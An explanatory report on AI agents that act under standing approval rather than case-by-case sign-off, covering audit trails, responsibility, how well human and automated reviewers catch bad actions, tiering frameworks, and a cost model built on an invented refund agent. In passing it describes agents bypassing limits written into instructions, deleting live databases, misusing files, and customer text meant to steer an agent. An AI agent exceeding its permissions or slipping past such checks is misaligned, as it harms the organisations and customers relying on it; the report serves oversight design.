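# AI agents that carry out decisions without case-by-case approval: audit trails, outcomes and responsibility

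## From recommending a decision to carrying it out

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools to reach a goal someone has set. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with instructions, memory and tools. A language model can draft an email or suggest an investment by itself. Stein of the UK AI Security Institute explains in *How are AI agents used?* (2026) that tools let it send the email or place the trade.

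Organisations now let agents issue refunds, reset passwords, change customer records and alter the servers that run their software. For much of this work, a manager authorises a whole class of actions once, and nobody approves each action individually. The organisation still has to be able to establish afterwards what the agent did, who authorised it, what resulted and who is responsible.

Automated decisions are much older than agents. Trading firms, for instance, have long used programs that place orders by fixed rules, which someone wrote in advance and could reread later. But an agent reads free text, works out its own steps and may choose different steps toward the same goal next time, so its code alone doesn't explain why it made a particular payment.

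### Three modes of operation

In the oldest arrangement, the system reads a case and recommends a decision, which an employee then carries out in another program under their own login. If the employee ignores the recommendation, nothing happens.

Under case-by-case approval, the system prepares each action, and an employee only reads it on a screen and clicks to accept or reject it before it goes ahead.

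Standing approval is permission given in advance for a class of actions within stated limits. A person approves the rule weeks or months ahead, and no one considers the particular case before the agent acts.

The model may produce the same output in all three modes, such as "refund $48 on this order". The modes differ only in what happens between that output and the refund, so the same mistake can have very different consequences. An agent with no tools for acting can mislead its user, as Stein notes, but it cannot do the damage itself, whereas agents with write access have deleted companies' live databases.

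The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out a finer scale. At one end, a person reviews and approves every action. At the next level, a person approves significant steps, such as any payment or database write, and can take over at any time. Further along, the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. At the far end, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

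Both Stein and IMDA separate this scale from a second one, the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. An agent that can make any payment, but only after a person clicks to approve it, has a wide range of action and little autonomy. Removing the click doesn't require any change to the tools, which is part of why it is so easy to move to standing approval. In some coding agents, a single setting turns off the permission prompts.

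One agent can also work in different modes for different tasks. IMDA describes a ticketing agent that Dayos, an automation company, uses for every internal IT request. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the fix, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as corrections to the accounting system's list of accounts, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer signs off before anything changes. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The need for approval therefore usually has to be judged for each class of actions rather than for the agent as a whole.

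*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when people approve an agent's decisions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states.

### How far agents already act on their own

The most direct official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), for which the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms about agents. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that 80% of responding firms had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year. The percentages are rough because about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire and they reported on themselves.

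A broader survey by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics produced a much higher figure. Of the 1,754 senior business and government leaders questioned, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, as EconoTimes reported in *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* in December 2026. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents. Some of the gap between 2% and 41% must come from the wording of the questions. A bank whose agent settles thousands of small matters within tight limits could truthfully say that the agent makes business decisions but does not have high autonomy.

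General business statistics do not show how many firms let AI agents carry out decisions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms were using AI in a business function around the turn of the year, and that 66% of users relied on it solely to augment tasks. The British statistics office, ONS, found that about 35% of firms with ten or more employees were using AI in June 2026, but its list of technologies has no separate entry for agents.

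Stein collected 177,436 tools for AI agents from public repositories and sorted them into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the last group's share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Stein could not observe whether an agent ever called a downloaded tool, and 90% of downloads were for software development. Even so, tools that let agents act have spread faster than permission to act unattended, at least in British finance.

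### An invented case: the refund agent

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month, averaging $60 each. The agent pays refunds of up to $200 by itself if the customer returned the item within the allowed period. A person approves larger ones. The head of customer operations signed this policy but doesn't see individual cases.

The requests add up to $600,000 a month, and one arrives about every four minutes, day and night. Fewer than 3,000 of them can exceed $200, because 3,000 requests for $200 each would already account for the whole $600,000. More than 7,000 must therefore fall within the agent's limit. The real number within the limit would be higher still, because those customers are asking for money too.

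Such a retailer would be ahead of its industry. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), a trade-press survey, 90% of retailers limited their agents to looking things up.

### The path of one refund

A customer asks for a $48 refund on a kettle. The agent collects the order, the delivery date and the warehouse's scan of the returned parcel. These records and the customer's message are the agent's input. The customer can write anything in the message, including text meant to steer the agent.

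From this material the model produces a recommendation: refund $48. At this point it is only text, and no money has moved.

A separate program then checks whether the proposed refund meets the policy, including whether the amount is $200 or less and whether the parcel came back in time. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, Aegis. It intercepts every tool call, the structured request by which an agent makes another program act, and returns one of three decisions: allow, block or pending. The refund for the kettle passes, but one for a $340 coffee machine would be marked pending and wait for a person.

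The check has to sit outside the model because, as IMDA warns, agents may bypass or "forget" limits written into their instructions, such as "never pay more than $200". IMDA advises enforcing human approval in the surrounding system where possible. In tests reported by Nian and colleagues, Aegis added little delay, a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the model itself typically takes between one and thirty seconds. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If every refund request led to one call, that rate would hold up about 120 of the retailer's legitimate refunds each month. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the team tested its own tool and used calls unlike a retailer's.

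The agent then needs a credential to reach the payment system. This is a digital key that the system accepts as proof that whoever presents it may issue refunds. The payment system checks the key but has no access to the refund policy. If the agent uses an employee's key, the payment system will record that employee as the one who issued the refund.

Now the agent makes the tool call to issue a $48 refund for this order number. Many agents make such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by Anthropic for how agents communicate with tools and data sources. A small program called an MCP server presents a system, such as the retailer's payment software, to the agent as a set of tools it can call.

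The payment system sends $48 towards the customer's card, marks the order as refunded and returns a message that it has accepted the request. These are the first changes outside the agent's own software.

The system should record each step as it happens. For each call, Aegis stores the tool's name, the full details of the request, the output, the time and the result of the rule check. The retailer would also want to store the version of the refund policy in force that night, because nothing else connects this payment to the head of customer operations.

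The outcome becomes known only later. The money reaches the customer after a few days, or the bank rejects the payment. A week later, a warehouse worker opens the parcel and finds an older kettle of a different make. None of this information passes through the agent, and the entry from that night still reads "accepted".

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

People often use these words interchangeably. Nian and colleagues distinguish them using the example of an office agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential material. The questions are then what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

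The goal is accountability, which exists when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. The paper breaks auditability down into five conditions. Auditing means reconstructing the system's behaviour from the evidence, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

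Whether the retailer's system was auditable depends on what it had recorded by the night it refunded the kettle. If nobody stored the return date, even a diligent auditor working three months later cannot recover it, and so cannot determine whether the refund complied with the rules. This is the reason for the paper's main claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

In their scheme, the responsible party may be a component, such as a faulty tool or another agent. Tracing a wrong payment to a component lets someone repair it, but the component cannot explain itself to a customer or repay the money. Accountability in an organisation therefore also requires an identified person, or the organisation itself, to answer for the result.

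Responsibility in this sense differs from legal liability. The person responsible for a refund process is the one whose job is to see that it works, explain it when it fails and put things right. Liability means that a court or a statute obliges someone to pay compensation or a penalty. The two can fall on different parties. If the agent wrongly withholds $48 that the retailer owed under its contract with the customer, the retailer may have to pay even though no employee was careless. If the head of customer operations set the limit at $200 without looking at any fraud figures, the company can hold that person responsible even if only the company lost money and nobody outside it has a legal claim.

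### What case-by-case approval used to supply

Before the retailer had an agent, a clerk opened each request, looked at the order and the return, and clicked "approve". The click meant that someone had compared the case with the rules, however quickly, and it tied the payment to a named person. The system stored that name with the date and time, which created an audit trail that nobody had needed to design.

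Because one click supplied all three, organisations rarely had to think about them separately. Standing approval removes the click, so each must be supplied another way. The rule check now compares the case with the rules, but it tests only the conditions someone wrote down. In the retailer's case, these are the amount and return date, so the check doesn't cover whether the parcel contains the right kettle, though the clerk may not always have noticed that either. Engineers must also specify, field by field, what goes into the record.

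The named person is the hardest to replace. The head of customer operations is named as responsible for every refund the agent pays alone, but signed the document accepting that responsibility before any of those customers wrote in. Suppose a manager asks in June who approved the $48 refund for the kettle. Under the old system, the retailer could have named a clerk who had looked at the order. Now it can show the manager a policy and a rule check that the refund passed, but the only person it can name is an executive who didn't know about the refund until the manager asked.

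## How much protection a person's approval of each action gives

When a clerk approved each refund, this protected the retailer only if the clerk would have refused a wrong one. The retailer can truthfully say that a person approves every refund whether the clerk spends three minutes on each request or eight seconds. For 10,000 requests a month, three minutes each adds up to 500 hours, or about three full-time jobs, while eight seconds each adds up to 22 hours.

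Eight seconds is about what people spent per decision in the most direct experiment on the subject.

### An experiment with three ways of giving permission

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 scripted actions involving email, a calendar and an airport trip. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Yan calls these seven actions overreach and measured how many each design blocked.

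One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model screened each action first, allowed some and passed the rest to the participant. People in the third group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve each action | Automated review first | Rules written in advance |
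|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review, after adjustment for the particular actions and their order. Only the first gap remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

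Only 15 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group ran under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. The total is therefore weak evidence against rules written in advance. The day's tasks never required the assistant to read bank transactions or private messages, so a "never" rule for private information would not have interfered with them. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it, and they then approved 32 of the 46 requests.

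The automated reviewer removed eight harmless prompts but passed all seven excess actions to the participant, so the 53.9% in the table also measures human judgment.

People who approved each action let four in ten excess actions through. Some of those approvals were hardly mistakes, since 30 of the 34 people in that group agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the group still approved 32% of the excess actions. People running their own errands can widen the task whenever they like, but a refund clerk spends the retailer's money under the retailer's policy. Yan measured how often people agree to more than they asked for, so a clerk's rate of missing policy breaches could be higher or lower.

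The experiment has other limits. No real money or messages were at stake, and the simulated day took only a few minutes. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the results cannot show why people who wrote rules approved more when asked. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group after random assignment had ended. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gap with per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. Participants wrote only ten "allow" rules in total, so the study has little bearing on standing approval like the retailer's, where most actions run without a prompt.

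### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias and approval fatigue can both lead a reviewer to approve actions they should refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes automation bias as people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue occurs when people have answered so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't correct automation bias, which can affect a reviewer from the first case.

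Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

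Fatigue could explain the 12-point fall, but not why more than four in five testers approved the command early on, before many prompts had piled up. They may have done so because of automation bias, because they did not understand the command, or because they did not much care what happened to code that wasn't theirs.

Anthropic reports that people accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, so the rates for prompts and plans aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that users engage more with a proposal they can understand and have a view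 about.

Yan's participants stopped 60% of excess actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous ones. Differences between the set-ups probably explain much of the gap. In Yan's simulation, seven of 18 actions were excessive, the screen described each in plain language, and judging them was the participant's only job. Anthropic's testers met one bad command, written as code, in the middle of other work. Refund approvals fall between the two, because the requests are easy to read but wrong ones are rare. Suppose 200 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests lead the agent to propose a wrong refund. If clerks caught 60%, the retailer would still pay 80 of them, worth $4,800 at the average of $60. If they caught 13.6%, it would pay about 173, worth roughly $10,400. These rates don't transfer directly to a refund desk, but neither experiment supports a budget that assumes clerks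 catch every wrong refund.

Asking a person to approve more actions can make their approval less protective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every request uses up. A reviewer will read each of five requests, but after three hundred routine ones may approve a harmful one out of habit. Turan's results come from a model, not from observing reviewers, but Anthropic's testers behaved much as Turan assumes.

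Software practitioners describe the same experience in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they suggest.

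The survey also gives some grounds for keeping people involved. Of those who answered, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. People seem to pay more attention to requests they recognise as risky. Based on the interviews, Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a system shouldn't treat it as evidence that the person wants such actions to run automatically.

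Mitchell and colleagues think the harm to reviewers outlasts temporary fatigue, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to step in when it fails. A clerk who only approves an agent's proposals no longer searches orders or questions customers, and may slowly become worse at recognizing a suspicious return. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work unaided, rotate between tasks, and in some cases record their own decision before they see the agent's.

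Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way. Their argument is reasonable, but it comes from a position paper, and much of the paper's evidence on lost skills is from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. No one has yet measured how much skill people lose over years of approving agents' actions.

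### What the reviewer can see

An attentive person can still approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't reveal the harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, actions ran under automatic approval, often because users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. Some reports fell into both groups.

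The 80 cases suggest that too many prompts lead people to abandon approval, and they show what happens afterward. In the 31 cases, approval failed more directly. A prompt may display a short command such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever instructions the file contains. The user sees the command but not what it will do to the files. The study cannot show how often approval works, because a user who refuses a bad command has no reason to file a public report.

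The retailer's clerk has a similar problem if the screen shows only "refund $48, return received, within policy". The clerk is then checking the agent's summary, and reading it carefully won't reveal that the parcel holds the wrong kettle, though a photograph of the opened parcel might. IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short, state the risk clearly, and require a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects a high-risk action. Its example is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language.

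### Software as the reviewer

If people review so unevenly, another program might do better. Claude Code's auto mode replaces the human approver with a second language model. Simple rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, and the second model reviews the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

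In the review, a fast filter first blocks anything doubtful, and the model then reconsiders the blocked cases more carefully. When Anthropic ran this on 10,000 of its employees' real tool calls, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. At one call per refund request, the two stages would hold up 40 legitimate requests each month instead of 850. The second stage also released some dangerous actions, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. That 17% is nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

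In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission to take an action the user had not mentioned. Vague instructions make that error more likely. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target or scale of the action was not. According to Yan's summary, automated review missed some actions that it should have referred to a person.

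Later figures for auto mode look better. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It stopped 800 that the human tester had approved, while humans stopped six that auto mode had let through. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions. Anthropic also sells the product and designed the tests. Still, the gap of 800 to six is too wide for these problems to change which of the two blocked more dangerous commands.

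Practice has already moved away from case-by-case approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been Claude Code's default on every plan since version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

An automated reviewer that reads only the proposed command can miss its effects, just as a person can. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard clean-up command that removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the reviewer never sees. The paper's tool, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the effects to a reviewing model, and then keeps the result or rolls it back. On 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. When the researchers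 hid the harm inside a tool that the command called, it occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. One of the six was Anthropic's auto mode, but it used another company's model as its reviewer, so the test doesn't measure the product as sold.

The retailer cannot copy this method directly, because restoring an earlier state does not return money already sent to a customer's bank. But the retailer can calculate some effects before it pays. A human or automated reviewer who sees what the total refunded on an order would be after the proposed payment would spot a second refund for the same kettle.

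### Telling careful review from a reflex

An organisation that has people approve an agent's actions needs to know whether they are really reviewing them. IMDA suggests tracking two indicators. The first is the override rate, which is the share of the agent's actions that reviewers reject or modify. A low rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without really examining them. The second is response time, because quick approvals may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

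A low override rate also fits an agent that is nearly always right. If reviewers never reject a correct proposal, then

override rate = share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch.

The override rate, the share of refunds that clerks reject, doesn't show how many wrong refunds they miss. Suppose clerks at the retailer review all 10,000 refunds. If the agent is wrong in 1% of cases and the clerks catch every error, they reject 100 refunds, an override rate of 1%, and the retailer pays no wrong refunds. If the agent is wrong in 10% of cases and the clerks catch one error in ten, the override rate is still 1%, but the retailer pays 900 wrong refunds, worth $54,000 a month.

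A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may be improving or the clerks may be giving up. Response time helps only a little, since an experienced clerk can deal properly with a simple return in seconds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time rises as cases become more complex, and whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake. A clerk who spends eight seconds on both a returned kettle and a disputed order of 30 items probably isn't examining the order.

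To tell the two retailers apart, someone has to know the right answer in at least some cases. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. If 50 errors were planted at each retailer, the first retailer's clerks would catch all 50 and the second's about five. The system would have to block payment of the planted refunds. Alternatively, a colleague could carefully recheck 200 approved refunds from each retailer. The first retailer's sample would contain no wrong refunds and the second's about 18, since 900 of its 9,900 approved refunds are wrong. Rechecking has the advantage of using real errors, which may be subtler than invented ones.

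This monitoring covers employees as well as the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could reuse the data to judge staff performance, and that a measure loses its value once people work towards it. Clerks with a target for overrides can meet it by refusing customers who deserve their money, and clerks with a minimum review time can wait before they click.

### What a weak approval still provides

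Even weak approval gives some protection. People who approved each action stopped about four of Yan's seven excess actions, all of which would have gone ahead without a check. Clerks who miss subtle errors may well notice a gross one, such as a refund of $4,800 for a $48 kettle. Approval also slows the agent down. Without it, a faulty agent could repeat a wrong refund as fast as the payment system accepts requests. A clerk who takes eight seconds over each refund can approve at most 450 an hour, and has some chance of noticing that the last 20 were identical.

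Software can also catch gross errors and slow the agent down, and it does both more dependably than a clerk. A limit on the amount stops the $4,800 refund every time, and a cap on refunds per hour slows the agent at any hour. Software can't replace the clerk as the person recorded as approving the payment, but if the clerk approved it in eight seconds, the record may only identify someone to blame who had little chance of preventing the error.

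Clicking through 10,000 requests at eight seconds each takes the clerk about 22 hours. In that time, the clerk could instead spend three minutes on each of about 440 requests, provided the retailer can tell which ones need it.

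## Deciding which actions may run without individual approval

A clerk who has time for 440 careful reviews a month can't open all 10,000 requests to find the 440 that most need review, so the retailer has to decide beforehand which types of action need a person. It lists every type of action the agent could take and scores each on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The scores determine each type's tier, which sets the level of review. Someone writes and signs a standing approval for the types that may run without individual approval.

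### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is guidance for organisations that have to do this sorting. The government launched it in January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The launch announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it a living document and invites organisations to send in their own case studies. (MDDI is the country's digital ministry.)

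The framework is voluntary. In May, a member of parliament asked what would turn it into enforceable standards. MDDI (2026) did not say what would trigger that change, but said it would keep monitoring how each sector used agents. In October, a minister told parliament that existing guidelines and regulations already apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026).

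For scoring, IMDA separates factors that make a mistake more harmful from those that make it more likely. A mistake does more harm if the agent handles sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes steps that are hard to reverse, such as emailing an outsider. Mistakes are more likely when the task is complex, when the agent chooses its own steps, or when it reads material from untrusted sources. IMDA gives no weights, so two careful organisations could rank the same action differently. It also notes that an ordinary program with fixed steps suits some tasks better than an agent does.

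IMDA advises human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and it lists payments among its examples of irreversible actions. Read literally, that would require a clerk to go back to approving every $48 refund. MDDI's May reply was firmer, telling organisations not to let high-stakes or irreversible actions go ahead without human review. Yet IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, and one of its case studies describes an agent that pays all of a company's salaries under a single monthly authorisation. These positions are consistent only if reviewing a class of payments in advance counts as human review, which neither body says outright.

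### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

The framework's most detailed example of tiering is Dayos's IT ticketing agent. Dayos built the agent on Hero, a product it sells, and replaced ServiceNow, a commercial ticketing system, with the agent. The switch took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review.

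| Share of tickets | Examples | Dayos's rating | What the agent does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Low severity, fully reversible | Proposes a fix and adjusts it until the ticket closes | The employee who asked confirms the fix; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, mapping corrections, failed connections between systems | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Reads logs, finds the probable cause and proposes a fix | An engineer signs off before anything changes |
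| 10% | Releases of new software, security changes, permission changes | High severity, hard to reverse | Nothing | People do the work themselves |

For the audits, the agent stores its reasons for classifying each ticket, along with a confidence score. IMDA calls the audits "biweekly", which could mean every two weeks or twice a week. Dayos says it may later allow limited automation for some of the top tier if safeguards improve.

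Access requests don't seem to belong in the lowest tier. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but can't undo what an employee has already read or copied. The employee who asked for the access will confirm that it works, but is the wrong person to judge whether they should have it. If the agent grants access wrongly, the mistake could go uncorrected for two weeks, or much longer if the audit sample misses it. The agent can't make permission changes at all, though these sound very similar to access requests, and the published account doesn't explain how the two differ.

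Dayos supplied this account and has a commercial interest in it. In a press release about its place in the framework, Dayos (2026) says that its tiers match IMDA's recommendations. The case study describes a workable way to sort actions, but it includes no error counts, audit results or other evidence that the agent handles the 60% well.

### MSD's five levels

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, assigns each agent, rather than each action, to one of five levels of agency based on what the agent can do, which data it can reach and how closely people oversee it. Agents at low levels go through a light approval process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those higher up need a review by the team responsible for the company's overall IT design, with testing where appropriate. MSD won't switch on the higher levels until it has installed software that enforces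 policy while agents run. By default, agents built into a supplier's product must stay within that product.

MSD's levels suit a company with more agents than a central team could examine action by action, but they are too coarse for a single agent. The retailer's agent sends both money and status messages, so a level strict enough for the payments would delay the messages for no benefit. A large organisation could reasonably use both methods, using MSD's levels to decide how closely to examine a new agent before launch and Dayos's tiers to decide what the agent may then do alone.

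### Sorting the retailer's actions

"Handle refunds" is too broad to score. Split into separate actions, the retailer's list might look like this:

| Action | Likely harm from a mistake | Can the retailer undo it? | Is individual review realistic? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer where a refund stands | A wrong date | Yes, with a second message | No, the volume is too high | Automatic |
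| Pay up to $200 when the parcel came back in time | Loss of up to $200 | Only before the payment settles | Yes, but it takes hundreds of hours | Automatic within limits |
| Pay more than $200 | Loss of a larger sum | Only before the payment settles | Yes | A clerk approves |
| Pay when the warehouse has no record of the parcel | The customer may keep both goods and money | Only before the payment settles | Yes | A clerk approves |
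| Refuse a refund | A customer goes without money the retailer owes | Yes, if the customer complains | Yes | A clerk decides |
| Send a refund to a different card | A thief may collect it | Rarely | Yes, after an identity check | Closed to the agent |

Payments up to $200 are the hardest to classify. They are only partly reversible, so at Dayos each one would need a sign-off. The argument for letting them run without individual approval is that review would cost more than it saves, which the retailer can test with a short calculation.

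### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the share of cases the agent gets wrong, *L* the loss from one error, *d* the share of errors a reviewer catches and *c* the cost of reviewing one case. Without review, the expected loss per case is *p* × *L*. With review, the retailer pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L*. Review is the cheaper option when

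*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a slightly more general version of the rule for software that reads financial documents. An older form, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work from 1977, leaves out *d* because it assumes that review prevents the whole loss.

Suppose a clerk costs the retailer $40 an hour, so a three-minute review costs $2. Suppose also that the agent is wrong in 2% of cases and the clerk catches half the errors. The break-even loss per error is then $2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.02), or $200. Reviewing all 10,000 refunds would cost $20,000 a month. The agent's 200 errors, at an average of $60 each, would cost $12,000, and the clerks would prevent about $6,000 of that. The retailer would be $14,000 a month worse off than with no review.

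The $200 result matches the retailer's existing limit, but that match depends on the estimates used. The catch rate is the least certain of these, because experiments on human reviewers have produced very different figures. If clerks caught 20% of errors instead of 50%, the break-even loss would rise to $500.

The error rate also varies by type of refund. If the agent is wrong in only 0.5% of cases where the warehouse has opened the parcel, review is worth its cost only for refunds above $800. If it is wrong in 10% of cases where nobody has scanned the parcel, review is worth its cost above $40. A single dollar limit for all refunds therefore wastes clerks' time on some cases and lets through others that should be reviewed. The document-recognition paper reaches a similar conclusion about applying one confidence threshold to every field on a form.

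More cases may pass the test than the clerks have time to review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a fixed number of reviews saves the most when they go to the cases with the largest expected saving, here *d* × *p* × *L* − *c*. With the same clerk, reviewing a $400 refund with a 2% chance of error saves $2 on average. Reviewing a $100 refund with no return scan and a 10% chance of error saves $3, so the clerk should review it first. The proof depends on accurate error probabilities, which the retailer can get only by checking how past refunds turned out.

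### Where the calculation misleads

An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month with a 2% error rate could make 200 scattered mistakes every month, or it could work perfectly in 49 months out of 50, then misread the policy and pay all 10,000 refunds wrongly. The average loss is $12,000 a month either way, so the break-even rule gives the same answer, but the bad month costs $600,000. Agents are prone to the second kind of failure because every case passes through the same model and instructions, so one careless edit can change thousands of decisions.

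When errors come in runs like this, a few reviews can save far more than the rule implies, because whoever catches one error can stop the rest. Suppose a clerk checks one refund in every 100, which costs $200 a month, and catches half the errors. In the bad month, the clerk would notice the problem after about 200 wrong refunds on average, and the loss would be around $12,000 instead of $600,000. This assumes that a clerk who misses the error once is just as likely to catch it at the next check, which won't be true if the clerk misunderstands the policy in the same way as the agent.

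A rate limit reduces losses from faster failures. An agent stuck in a loop and paying one average refund every second would send out $216,000 in an hour. With a limit of 40 refunds an hour, about three times the retailer's normal rate, it would send out $2,400. The limit doesn't stop an agent from paying the wrong people at the usual speed, so the retailer also needs the sample checks.

Errors can also spread into other systems. When the agent refunds the kettle and marks it as returned, the stock system may offer it for sale, and a second customer may then buy a kettle that isn't there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for this to a simple cost model. Without the term, the model's best policy is to review either every action or none. With it, about a fifth of an agent's actions should be reviewed when the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of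 review, and nearly all of them when it is 80%. The retailer can't copy these shares, because they depend on an assumed rate of spread rather than a measured one, but they are a good reason to distrust a calculation that counts only the $48.

Small payments cause a different problem, because people learn where the limits are. At a 2% error rate, reviewing a $30 refund saves the retailer 30 cents and costs $2, so it isn't worth having a clerk review one. A fraudster could then make 300 false claims of $30 each and collect $9,000. The remedy is a cumulative cap on the total paid to each customer over a period. With a cap of $300 in any 30 days, the eleventh $30 refund goes to a clerk. A fraudster with many accounts can get around that, so the retailer would want similar caps for each card and delivery address.

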